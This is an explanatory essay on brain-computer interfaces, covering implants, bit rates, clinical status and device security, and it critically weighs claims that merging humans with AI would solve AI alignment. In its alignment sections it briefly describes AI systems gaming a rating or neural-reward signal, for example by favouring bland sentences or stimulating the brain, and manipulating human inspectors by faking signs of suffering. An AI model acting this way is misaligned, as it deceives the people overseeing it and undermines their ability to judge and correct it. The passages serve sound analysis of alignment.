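# Brain-Computer Interface Security and the Case for Merging Humans with AI

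## What brain-computer interfaces do today and what alignment means

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or data. Some also send signals into the brain. According to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, the field began in the early 1970s with experiments in steering a cursor by electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Most medical work on BCIs today serves people with severe paralysis. When someone who can no longer speak or move a hand tries to do so, the attempt still produces brain activity that software can translate into words or cursor movements.

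Some technologists hope for much more from BCIs. The journalist Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge* that Elon Musk, who founded the BCI company Neuralink in 2016, expects humans and machines to become one, an event that Silicon Valley calls "the Merge". A younger company, Merge Labs, is named after the idea. Part of the case for merging is that it would make AI safer, because joining people to advanced AI would keep human values inside the system. Judging that argument requires knowing what a BCI does and what AI researchers mean by alignment.

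### From neuron to cursor

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical discharges called spikes, which a brain-computer interface can use to move a cursor. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, used by a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. In 2023, surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. That region also turned out to carry usable signals about hand movement, so he can use the same implants to speak and to move a mouse pointer.

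When he imagines moving his right hand, neurons near the electrodes change their rate of firing, and each electrode picks up a tiny voltage. An amplifier enlarges the difference between the electrode and a reference point, so that interference common to both, such as mains hum, largely cancels out. A converter then measures each electrode's voltage 30,000 times a second. Software keeps the frequency band that contains spikes and calculates two numbers for each electrode. The first is how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which is roughly a count of spikes, and the second is the power in the band. With 256 electrodes, the software produces 512 numbers every 10 to 20 milliseconds.

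Those numbers go to the decoder, the software that turns recorded neural activity into text, speech or movement. The cursor's decoder is a recurrent neural network, a trained model that uses recent as well as current activity to set the cursor's direction and speed. Another decoder detects clicks. Each day the man spends about nine minutes steering towards targets on the screen so that the software can match his neural activity to the movements he must have intended.

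His speech decoder uses signals from the same electrodes. Every 80 milliseconds it calculates a probability for each sound of English, and language models then assemble the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Each sentence therefore reflects the statistics of English as well as his brain activity, which complicates any claim that such an interface transmits a person's thoughts as they are.

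This man's implant has no radio. Cables run through his skin to a cart with four computers, and he cannot use the system away from home. The main obstacle to removing the cables is bandwidth. At 30,000 samples a second each, 256 electrodes produce 7.68 million samples a second, while Bluetooth Low Energy, the radio standard best suited to implants, carries under 2 million bits a second. Wi-Fi can carry more, but Lee and colleagues put its power consumption at 300 to 800 milliwatts, compared with 1 to 100 for Bluetooth, and the heat makes it poorly suited to fully implanted devices.

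Neuralink's implant, the N1, compresses the data it records before transmitting them. Neuralink says the implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, chips that process the signals inside a sealed case, and a battery that charges wirelessly. The compressed data leave the head by Bluetooth, according to Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*, and the company's application decodes them.

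### From pulse generator to neuron

Stimulation sends signals into the nervous system instead of recording them. A neurostimulator is an implant that delivers electrical pulses to the brain, spine or nerves as treatment. The best-known such treatment is deep brain stimulation (DBS), used mostly for Parkinson's disease. A clinician chooses the settings on a programmer, the external device that reads and changes an implant's configuration. The programmer transmits them to a pulse generator under the patient's skin, which sends pulses down a wire to contacts in a small structure deep in the brain, usually the subthalamic nucleus or the internal part of the globus pallidus. The pulses alter the activity of the surrounding neurons, and movement improves, although Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* that the mechanism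 is still only partly clear.

Conventional DBS is open-loop, meaning the pulses continue at the same settings whatever state the patient is in. An adaptive DBS implant also measures rhythmic activity of 13 to 30 cycles a second in the brain region it stimulates. This activity tracks the severity of the patient's motor symptoms, and the implant raises or lowers the stimulation to match. Such a system is closed-loop because it repeatedly records brain activity and adjusts stimulation without a person approving each step.

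Read access is the ability to record neural activity, and write access is the ability to change it. The N1 and the ALS patient's system only read, according to their developers. A conventional stimulator writes, while adaptive stimulators and some experimental BCIs do both. Researchers have stimulated the area of cortex that processes touch in people with implants, producing stable sensations of contact that help them handle objects more accurately.

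None of this comes close to putting a sentence or a belief into anyone's head. Reading from the brain is also limited. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* points out that today's best speech decoders take their signal from motor areas, where the brain is already trying to produce output, and not from the regions behind preference, memory and spontaneous thought. Vance's description of AI fused into the brain of Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, therefore greatly overstates what the hardware does. Arbaugh's implant records intended movements, and software elsewhere interprets them. A full merger, in which a person and an AI are so closely coupled that they think or decide as one system, would need much more access to the brain, for both reading and writing.

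### Worn and implanted devices

How much a BCI can read depends heavily on where its electrodes are. An EEG cap carries almost no risk of injury, but *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* lists its drawbacks: noise and movement disturb the signal, the wearer needs help setting it up each day, and electrodes on the scalp pick up less information than electrodes in or on the brain.

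Implants recover the detail but require surgery. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex can pick out single neurons, though stiff ones may cause inflammation and scarring that degrade the signal over time. This has not happened so far in the man with ALS, and more than 90% of the electrodes on each grid still detected spikes after 19 months. Other designs give up some resolution to protect the tissue. Two American companies make such devices. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface, while Synchron threads a mesh tube called the Stentrode through a blood vessel until its 16 electrodes lie beside the motor cortex. The clinical review *Brain-computer interface* explains that Synchron's route avoids opening the skull.

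### Clinical status in December 2026

Neurostimulators are established medical devices. Regulators have approved deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and dystonia, and for epilepsy and obsessive-compulsive disorder that resist other treatment. Its use for depression and Alzheimer's disease is still experimental. Implants that decode intended movement or speech are much newer, and nearly all are still in trials.

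The exception is NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle that helps people with spinal cord injuries to grasp. China's medical regulator approved it in March 2026. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) calls it the first implantable BCI in its device class to win market approval anywhere. China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) reported that the company expected the first patient to receive it in clinical use by the end of the year.

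NEO is a modest device by the standards of the field. Its eight contacts rest on the membrane that covers the brain, and its output drives an air-powered glove. The trials behind the approval followed 36 implantations for 18 months. Every patient was able to grasp by brain control at home, and there were no serious adverse events from the device. These details come from Paradromics' *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*. Paradromics is a competitor with an interest in playing NEO down, but the figures it gives are favourable.

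In the United States, Neuralink is furthest along. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which the company describes as the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study that supplies the main evidence for deciding whether a device may be sold. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then, and people with ALS may be eligible for the new study. The announcement did not include the number of participants or the length of the trial. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has approved the trial but the implant itself is still investigational.

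Paradromics is at an earlier stage. It has FDA permission for a feasibility study of the Connexus, an implant meant to restore speech and computer control, and it began recruiting in February 2026. Precision Neuroscience has had clearance for its surface film since 2025, but only for implantation of up to 30 days.

| Device | Electrodes | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep brain stimulators | A few contacts deep in the brain | Treating movement disorders and some other conditions | Established treatment |
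| NEO (Neuracle) | 8, outside the brain's covering membrane | Grasping with a powered glove | On the market in China by approval of March 2026 |
| N1 (Neuralink) | 1,024, in the cortex | Computer control | Investigational, with a pivotal trial approved |
| Stentrode (Synchron) | 16, in a blood vessel | Control of external devices | Investigational, in feasibility studies |
| Connexus (Paradromics) | In the cortex | Speech and computer control | Investigational, in a feasibility study |

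Investigational devices can already matter a great deal to the people who have them. The man in the study by Card and colleagues used his for more than 3,800 hours at home with no researcher present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and held a full-time job. He rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct, but that category is generous, since it includes "very decision because you will see so many jokes". He is also only one man, and Mavrych and colleagues advise treating results from single participants or very small groups as proof of concept. That seems right for nearly everything in this field apart from the stimulators.

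### Alignment and security

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves intend and value. This is difficult because developers cannot give a system their intentions directly. Instead, they give it something measurable, often a score, and training shapes the system to raise that score.

The sentence ratings show how this can go wrong. Suppose a company trained a speech decoder to maximise the share of sentences that its users mark as correct. (Card and colleagues did not do this. They trained theirs to match brain activity to sentences whose wording they already knew or the man had confirmed.) The decoder could raise that share by decoding more accurately, or by showing short, commonplace sentences that a tired person would accept rather than correct, and a higher score would not show which had happened. After a year, users might be saying blander things than they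 meant, even though the company's figures were excellent and the decoder was doing what its training rewarded.

A wrong goal differs from an ordinary mistake like the garbled sentence about jokes. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but greater ability does not correct a wrong goal and may make the problem worse, since a more capable decoder would be better at finding sentences that people let pass. In a speech aid, the result is a nuisance, perhaps a sad one. The worry about advanced AI is that the same gap between score and intention could appear in systems that plan and act on their own, where far more is at stake.

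Security means keeping a system and its data safe from interference and failure, and engineers usually divide it into three goals. Confidentiality means that private data stay private. The ALS patient's system saved recordings from his personal use to train later decoders, except when he switched on a "privacy mode", and anyone who copied those files without permission would breach confidentiality. Integrity means that data and commands stay unaltered. It fails if an intruder changes the settings of a deep brain stimulator, which is one form of brainjacking, the unauthorised control of a brain implant. Availability means that the device keeps working, and it can fail without an attacker, for example if a cable breaks. When the ALS patient's BCI is off, he communicates through a head-operated mouse or an interpreter, at six or seven words a minute.

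Alignment and security can fail separately. A decoder that no one has hacked may still pursue the wrong goal, and an attacker may take control of a well-aligned one. Merging a person with an AI might give the person's values more influence over what the AI does, but it would also give the AI, and anyone who hacked it, a path to the person's brain. Anyone assessing a proposal for merger should therefore ask whether it removes the alignment problem or moves it inside a person and adds a security problem.

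## State what a merger proposal claims

The word "merge" can mean many things. In *The Merge* (2017), a blog post with the same title as Vance's article, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it could involve plugging electrodes into the brain or just becoming close friends with a chatbot. He also thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds steer what people do and how they feel. If a phone habit counts as merging, then merging is easy but offers no protection from an AI with the wrong goals.

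In 2021 Robert Long proposed a more useful division, which the pseudonymous writer niplav summarises in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* as enhancement, merger and alignment aid. Enhancement makes people more capable, merger couples them with an AI, and alignment aid uses recordings of the brain to train AI better. Enhancement includes two separate hopes, that people in general will keep up with AI and that researchers will become clever enough to align it, so there are four claims in all. An advocate who switches between them can seem to have a stronger case than any one of them provides, so it helps to state each with its own premises.

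### Keeping up with AI

Musk gave the best-known version to Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). Musk's complaint was about output. Someone using a phone sends information by moving two thumbs, and an AI that has to wait for thumbs is "just going to go by itself". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people.
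2. People can influence what such an AI does only if they exchange information with it fast enough to take part in its decisions.
3. Brain-computer interfaces can make the exchange fast enough.
4. Therefore, people with these interfaces can keep up with AI and keep their influence over it.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, reached a similar position in *My techno-optimism* (2023) by ruling out alternatives. One was to put the most advanced AI under a single world body, but in each of nine informal polls he ran on social media, a majority preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to giving any one group a monopoly. Another was to have many competing AIs check one another. He expected the strongest to pull ahead by improving itself, and thought even a stable balance among AIs might leave humans as their pets. He also expected someone to eventually build a system that thinks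 a thousand times faster than people do, and people working with their hands could not compete with it. Brain-computer interfaces appealed to him because they might cut the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds.

In *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024, Dean W. Ball also thought augmentation was probably the only way to cope with the amount of new information and invention AI would produce. But he thought devices worn outside the skull, or even a breakthrough in user interface design, might be enough. Either would be much cheaper than what Musk proposes and wouldn't require surgery.

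Urban asked Musk about the worry that even with a whole-brain interface, a person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that the interface would not solve every problem and called it "directionally correct". He conceded a lot here, because an interface that only slows the rate at which people fall behind does not establish the conclusion above. If it multiplies human speed by a fixed amount, an AI that keeps getting faster will eventually overtake its users. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, said in the introduction that he suspected merging was a "vain hope". None of these advocates of merging offered the measurements needed to support the third premise.

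More recent advocacy argues from competition. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reported that Musk tied this year's increase in Neuralink production to keeping pace with superintelligent AI. D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, told the TED 2026 conference that a colleague would get a brain chip first and that everyone else would hold out for a while and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He may be right, but people adopted smartphones for much the same reason, and that didn't show that smartphones were good for them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) observes that writers on this subject tend to present merging as both a struggle for survival and fate.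 A forecast that people will have to merge is a reason to examine the safety of merging more carefully.

### An AI that becomes part of the self

Musk also argued to Urban that a brain-computer interface connected to a personal AI would add a third layer to the brain. He described the two existing layers as the limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. People treat the limbic system's drives as their own, saying "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Musk expected them to treat the AI's ideas the same way, telling Urban, "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." A person who received a solution from the AI would feel that the solution was their own.

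1. An advanced AI is dangerous when it is a separate agent with goals of its own.
2. A fast and close enough connection makes the AI part of the person, as the cortex and the limbic system are.
3. A part of a person shares that person's goals.
4. Therefore, a closely connected AI shares the person's goals and is not dangerous to them.

Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it would be better to have one team whose members care about everyone's welfare. He therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a summary of Phoenix's TED talk, Phoenix cited a biological precedent, the joining of separate cells about two billion years ago that gave complex cells their mitochondria, the structures that supply them with energy. He argued that an AI that stays separate ends up replacing people.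 TED's description of the talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, summarizes his advice as "eat the AI".

Musk also imagined billions of people, each joined to their own AI, deciding the future together. Urban explained that this would spread power so widely that no single person or rogue system could easily do large-scale harm. However, this is an argument for distributing AI, and it would apply equally to billions of people with personal AIs on their desks. It supports merger only if a merged AI serves its owner more reliably than a separate one, which the numbered argument was supposed to show.

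The weak step is inferring what the AI is trying to do from how its output feels. The second premise is plausible if "part of the person" means that the AI's output feels like the person's own thinking. The third needs a stronger claim, that the AI is actually trying to get what the person wants. A system could produce thoughts that feel like someone's own while steering that person towards its developer's sales targets. It would be harder to resist than an outside adviser, because the person would not know there was anything to resist.

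Musk's own comparison does not help him here, because belonging to one self evidently does not produce agreement. In Urban's example, the limbic system wants to procrastinate while the cortex wants to get on with the job. niplav adds that the limbic system is a poor stand-in for the AI, since it is not an optimiser with different goals and more intelligence than the cortex. When people manage their appetites, they do so by being cleverer than them. Phoenix's analogy with mitochondria has the same problem. He also spoke of cancer, in which a cell stops behaving as part of the body while still belonging to it. The analogy also leaves open whether people would be the cell or the mitochondria, which can no longer live outside it.

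Urban himself could not hold on to the idea that the AI would *be* him. It suddenly made sense to him one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he confused them both and went back to picturing something that talked to him. Some critics start with a separate, philosophical doubt about who exists after such a change. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, for example, interprets Altman's "merge" as a euphemism for the disappearance of humanity.

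### Learning what people value from their brains

Alignment aid is the least dramatic use of brain-computer interfaces and in some ways the most promising. It needs only read access to the brain, and the person and the AI stay separate. The argument is that AI systems currently learn what people want from what people write, say and click, which are all weak evidence.

1. AI systems pursue the wrong goals partly because words and behaviour tell them too little about what people value.
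2. Neural data contain further information about what people value.
3. Developers can extract that information and train an AI to act on it.
4. Therefore, neural data can help to align AI.

Long makes the best case for this claim, partly because he presented it as a set of sketches that needed work. One sketch is to train a model to predict both a person's sentences and their brain activity, in the hope that it will reason about those sentences in a more human way. Another is to add brain recordings to the several alignment schemes in which a person judges an AI's answer or plan, often with a yes or no, and the AI learns from the judgment. A recording might show that the person approved but was uneasy, or laughed and was slightly disgusted at once. Ball went further and suggested that an AI with enough brain data might put a user's desires into words better than the user could.

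Suppose a town asks an AI to plan a new hospital, and a resident looks at the drawings while a device records her brain activity. She reacts strongly to one of them. She may care about the patients, the entrance may remind her of where her father died, or she may like the trees. These reactions matter in different ways to what the town should build, so the recording is useful only if it distinguishes them. niplav doubts that it could. The brain probably does not separate, in any form an AI could use, what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else or from their habits of action. The brain may not store values in any single place.

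Calibration is also difficult, because a decoder that detects unease has to be trained on examples of brain activity labeled as unease. Those labels will usually come from the person, who watches a film or reads a sentence and says how it felt. The decoder therefore depends on self-report, which neural data were meant to improve on. It may become quicker and more consistent than asking, but where people deceive themselves about what they want, it will tend to reproduce their errors. Today's speech decoders also don't record from the brain regions that underlie preference.

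Long replies that the data could help even if it doesn't contain a neat list of values. If ten theories of what the resident wants fit her words, and her brain activity rules out six of them, the AI has learned something. This seems right, but it may not be worth the trouble. Long asked whether a brain recording would do much better than having people rate things from one to ten, which costs almost nothing.

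The other objection is more serious because better recordings do not remove it. An AI that developers reward according to a neural signal has a reason to drive the signal. Write V for how good an outcome really is by the person's own standards, and S for the score that a decoder computes from their brain. In the simplest case,

S = V + E,

where E is everything else that moves the signal, such as mood, tiredness or the wording of the choice. The AI gains as much from raising E by one unit as from raising V by one. When it chooses among a few ordinary options, E may vary little and a high score does point to a good outcome. An AI that can search through millions of options, including millions of ways to present them, will find some where E is enormous. The imaginary speech decoder that favoured bland sentences had found a small E of this kind.

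If the AI can write to the brain as well as read it, the easiest way to get a high score may be to stimulate the brain until it produces one. For this purpose, developers should give the AI read-only access, which prevents such stimulation but not persuasion. niplav points out that a sufficiently capable system could manipulate a person who was only inspecting it, by changing its own workings so that the inspection tools displayed something emotionally moving, such as signs that it was suffering.

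A better reply is to change the AI's objective, so that it could use S as evidence to learn V instead of maximising S. A reaction that the AI caused by flattery or stimulation would carry no information about V, so the AI would have no reason to cause it. One scheme of this sort is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person and the AI pursue a goal that only the person knows, and the AI infers it from what the person does. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice it depends on the AI having an accurate model of E. If the AI mistakes the effect of its own wording for enthusiasm, it will become confident about the wrong values and then have less reason to accept corrections.

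The argument supports only the modest claim that neural data could be one more source of evidence about people, useful to a system that already handles such evidence properly. The third premise assumes that developers can train an AI to act on what it learns. Most of the alignment problem is in how to do that, and a brain-computer interface does not help with it.

### Making researchers clever enough to solve alignment

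The remaining claim accepts that alignment needs solving and proposes to improve the people working on it.

1. Alignment is unsolved partly because it is too hard for people with their present abilities in the time available.
2. Brain-computer interfaces can make people substantially more able.
3. Enhanced people will use the added ability to solve alignment before others use it to build dangerous AI.
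4. Therefore, brain-computer interfaces make it more likely that someone solves alignment in time.

niplav lists what enhancement might involve. A researcher could look up facts in the middle of a conversation, keep about eleven things in mind at once where people now manage seven, or send a colleague a complicated mental model without spending a week explaining it. Interfaces might also speed up neuroscience, and so bring forward whole-brain emulation, a running copy of a person's brain on a computer. Emulated researchers would share most human values and could work faster than people in bodies. Phoenix spoke of going from a thousand connections with the brain to perhaps a million, after which people might learn a language in an afternoon.

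No implant has done any of this, and Neuralink's is still investigational. In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in about eight to ten years, or around 2025 to 2027, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. He had chosen implants over genetics because a genetically improved child takes twenty years to grow up, which he thought was too long to wait.

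Even if enhancement works, the people building AI can use it too. Suppose that at today's pace alignment is 20 years away and dangerous AI is 15 years away. An implant that doubles every researcher's speed brings alignment in 10 years and dangerous AI in seven and a half. Dangerous AI still comes first, and legislatures, which work no faster than before, have half as long to prepare. So niplav expects interfaces that only raise intelligence to have no net effect on safety if everyone can get them.

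Advocates can fairly reply that building AI takes chips, power stations and a great deal of money as well as thought, while alignment may depend more on thought. If the implant doubled the pace of alignment research but sped up the building of AI by only 30%, alignment would take 10 years and dangerous AI about eleven and a half. So enhancement helps if it favours alignment by enough. Nobody knows whether it would, and these figures only illustrate what advocates have to show.

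Another way to get the same result is to control who receives the implants. A company that cared about alignment and had a long lead could supply them only to people working on alignment, a possibility that niplav takes seriously. This is hard to picture under current ownership, because the people building AI are well placed to get implants early. OpenAI, which builds some of the world's most capable AI systems, has invested in Merge Labs. Olson also reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build superintelligent AI, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can raise the children's intelligence.

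Whether more intelligent people would see the danger of advanced AI and stop building it depends on whether wisdom is separate from intelligence. If appreciating the risks only requires following long arguments quickly, enhancement should make more people cautious. But the people now building advanced AI are already very intelligent, and if their work is as dangerous as this argument assumes, intelligence has not been enough to stop them. niplav also worries that a small group given great intelligence might be corrupted by power.

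After collecting these arguments, niplav raised their estimate of the value of brain-computer interface research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but still preferred other work, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). Niplav had little confidence in the number and claimed no expertise in neuroscience or alignment. It still seems reasonable as a rough verdict that the idea deserves some research but is not enough to base a safety plan on.

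### Nobody has explained how merger would work

niplav's most damaging objection is that no advocate had written down what it would mean for a person and an AI to merge, or why this would make the AI safer. Musk had founded a company on the idea. A reader recommended Urban's essay as the best case available, and niplav read it, added a reply to the post and remained unpersuaded.

niplav then tried to supply the missing account. A person with an interface might rate possible outcomes, and the AI would work towards the ones with the highest ratings. People might take over the part of the AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave short-term tasks to the machine. A person might follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and catch anything suspicious, or might have the power to overrule its decisions. Each arrangement is clear enough to examine. Each is also something that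 a person could do with a keyboard, only more slowly. On this analysis "merging" turns out to mean faster interaction, and faster interaction helps only if some slower kind would already have kept the AI aligned.

This is a problem for the advocate because the interface is not needed to align an AI that is already aligned, and it would connect a person's brain to a misaligned AI, whose different goals may give it reason to work around the person.

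Of the several people who have written about merging since 2021, Buterin comes closest to an answer because he describes a real mechanism. He argues that if people give feedback at every step of a decision, developers have less incentive to hand high-level planning to the AI, which is then less likely to do something on its own that conflicts with human values. But neither of his examples involves the brain. One is an image editor in which artist and AI take turns, and the other is an AI design that separates planning from execution, with human feedback in between. He needs the brain-computer interface only to make the feedback fast enough, so his proposal is the faster interaction that niplav described, and it also depends on people understanding what they approve.

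In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expected that some people would "plug in" and that the merge would happen slowly, but he didn't describe it further. Ball compared the merge to the invention of writing and didn't specify a technology. Phoenix uses evolution to explain why separate things sometimes combine, but cells had hundreds of millions of years in which failed combinations could die out. In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy treats human superintelligence as a goal in its own right, alongside AI superintelligence, and calls his programme "bci/acc". A route to superintelligent humans would answer niplav's objection only if it also explained what keeps the AI's goals tied to the humans' goals.

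An adequate answer must state which signals pass in each direction, what happens when the person and the AI disagree, and why the connection changes what the AI is trying to do. Buterin partly addresses the first two. Neither he nor Ball, Altman or Phoenix explains the third, which is the gap niplav found.

### What Merge Labs and OpenAI say

Merge Labs, a company named after the idea, emerged from semi-secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others. Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) linked the company's creation to a belief among investors that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

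Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons than existing implants do, with less surgery. In an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, its founders described combining ultrasound with proteins. Ultrasound can travel centimetres into the brain, while the most aggressive implants reach a few millimetres. It can resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre, which is still larger than a single neuron. The proteins would sit in the neurons and change with the neurons' activity in a way that ultrasound could detect. Ultrasound may also be able to alter brain activity, which would give the device write access.

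Much of this does not exist yet. The company has not explained how the proteins would get into the brain. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough, and a dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, another co-founder, admitted that the work carried a lot of scientific risk and would probably take many years.

*Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for the investment. OpenAI described Merge Labs' mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and predicted that brain-computer interfaces would give anyone "a natural, human-centered way" to interact with AI. It expected AI to help by interpreting people's intent from limited and noisy signals. The post makes no claim about alignment. It does not suggest that connecting people to AI would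 keep the AI's goals in line with theirs, or that the investment is part of OpenAI's safety work.

Blania's motive was similar. He told Core Memory that very capable AI was coming and that people would need a device like this to be more creative, understand more and find the technology meaningful. Altman made a similar point in May 2026, when he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this remark with his older post. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, has joined Subsense, a start-up that hopes to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. He described the aim as merging the smartphone with the brain, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

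These claims are about what people could do and experience, so they belong with the argument that merging would help people keep up with AI. OpenAI did not make a safety argument when it invested in Merge Labs, so any case for calling the company a safety project has to come from another source.

Adding a timetable makes a merger proposal harder to defend. Musk told Urban that the pace of progress mattered a great deal because digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. Merge Labs asks people to "think in decades rather than years" in its launch announcement, quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs*. If superintelligent AI arrives sooner than that, the interface will come too late to do what Musk wanted, however well it works.

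## Measure whether a person could keep up with the AI

Musk's argument for merging is about speed. Researchers measure an interface's speed by its bit rate, the amount of information a person conveys through it each second. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options conveys three bits, because it settles three such questions. In general, a choice among N equally likely options conveys log2 N bits.

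### How to calculate a bit rate

In the usual test of cursor control, a screen shows a grid of targets, highlights one and waits for the person to select it. The standard formula is

B = log2(N − 1) × (C − W) / t,

where N is the number of targets, C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and t is the time in seconds. The formula treats one target as a delete key, which leaves N − 1 for the message. It subtracts wrong selections because someone writing a message would have to spend a correct selection on deleting each one. With 257 targets, each selection is worth log2 256, or 8 bits. A person who makes 60 correct and 4 wrong selections in 60 seconds has a net score of 56, and 56 × 8 / 60 is about 7.5 bits per second.

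Other researchers use a formula named after Jonathan Wolpaw, a pioneer of the field:

B = (1/T) × [log2 N + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2((1 − P)/(N − 1))],

where P is the share of selections that are correct and T is the time each one takes. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* works through a case with ten targets, four seconds per selection and no mistakes, which comes to 0.83 bits per second. For the person with 257 targets, the two formulas nearly agree, since Wolpaw's gives 7.6. They disagree badly about a poor performance. If the same person made 32 correct and 32 wrong selections, the first formula would give zero and Wolpaw's would give 3.2. A bit rate therefore means little unless the formula comes with it.

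In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a trial participant had reached 11.32 bits per second with a cursor, which it called a record for brain-computer interfaces. On a grid of 257 targets, that would be about 1.4 net correct selections a second. The company's first patient had reached almost 10 bits per second. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, warns that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare because the laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting. In the same announcement, Neuralink described a decoder trained on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. According to Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, the decoder cut some participants' calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, which may matter more to them than the record.

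Neuralink says 11.32 bits per second is better than most people without motor impairments can manage. That may be true on its own test, but scores depend heavily on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different measure of throughput and rated an ordinary mouse at 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second and a worn interface at 0.3 to 0.5. Comparing those mouse figures with Neuralink's record would make the implant look about twice as fast as a hand. Yet ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the best score within the company as 17.1, set by former employee Bliss Chapman, presumably with a mouse.

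Developers of speech decoders usually count words per minute instead. On 28 October 2026 Neuralink reported that a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week after implantation, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares this with two results from 2023. A Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with the same vocabulary size and 23.8% of words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78. Neuralink's error rate is about a quarter of Stanford's, but speed has hardly changed in three years. Neuralink has not said whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether it had set the sentences in advance.

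### Ten bits a second

A faster implant helps people keep up with AI only if they have more information to send. Zheng and Meister (2024) doubt that people do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whichever part of the body carries it out.

Their method is to set a task and count only the differences in behaviour that matter to it. In symbols,

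I = H(A) − H(A|C).

H(A) is the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It is zero for a faultless performance. Pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but holding a key down for 92 milliseconds rather than 91 does not.

An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute types two words, or about ten letters, a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this means the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

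The same conversion puts speech decoders on this scale:

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits per second, at one bit a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Man with ALS at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Stanford speech decoder, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech decoder, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 |
| San Francisco speech decoder, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narration at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 |

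Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information without having to act on it straight away, and found rates not far above a typist's, which suggests that slow fingers and tongues are not holding people back. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 65 bits' worth of arrangements, and a record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

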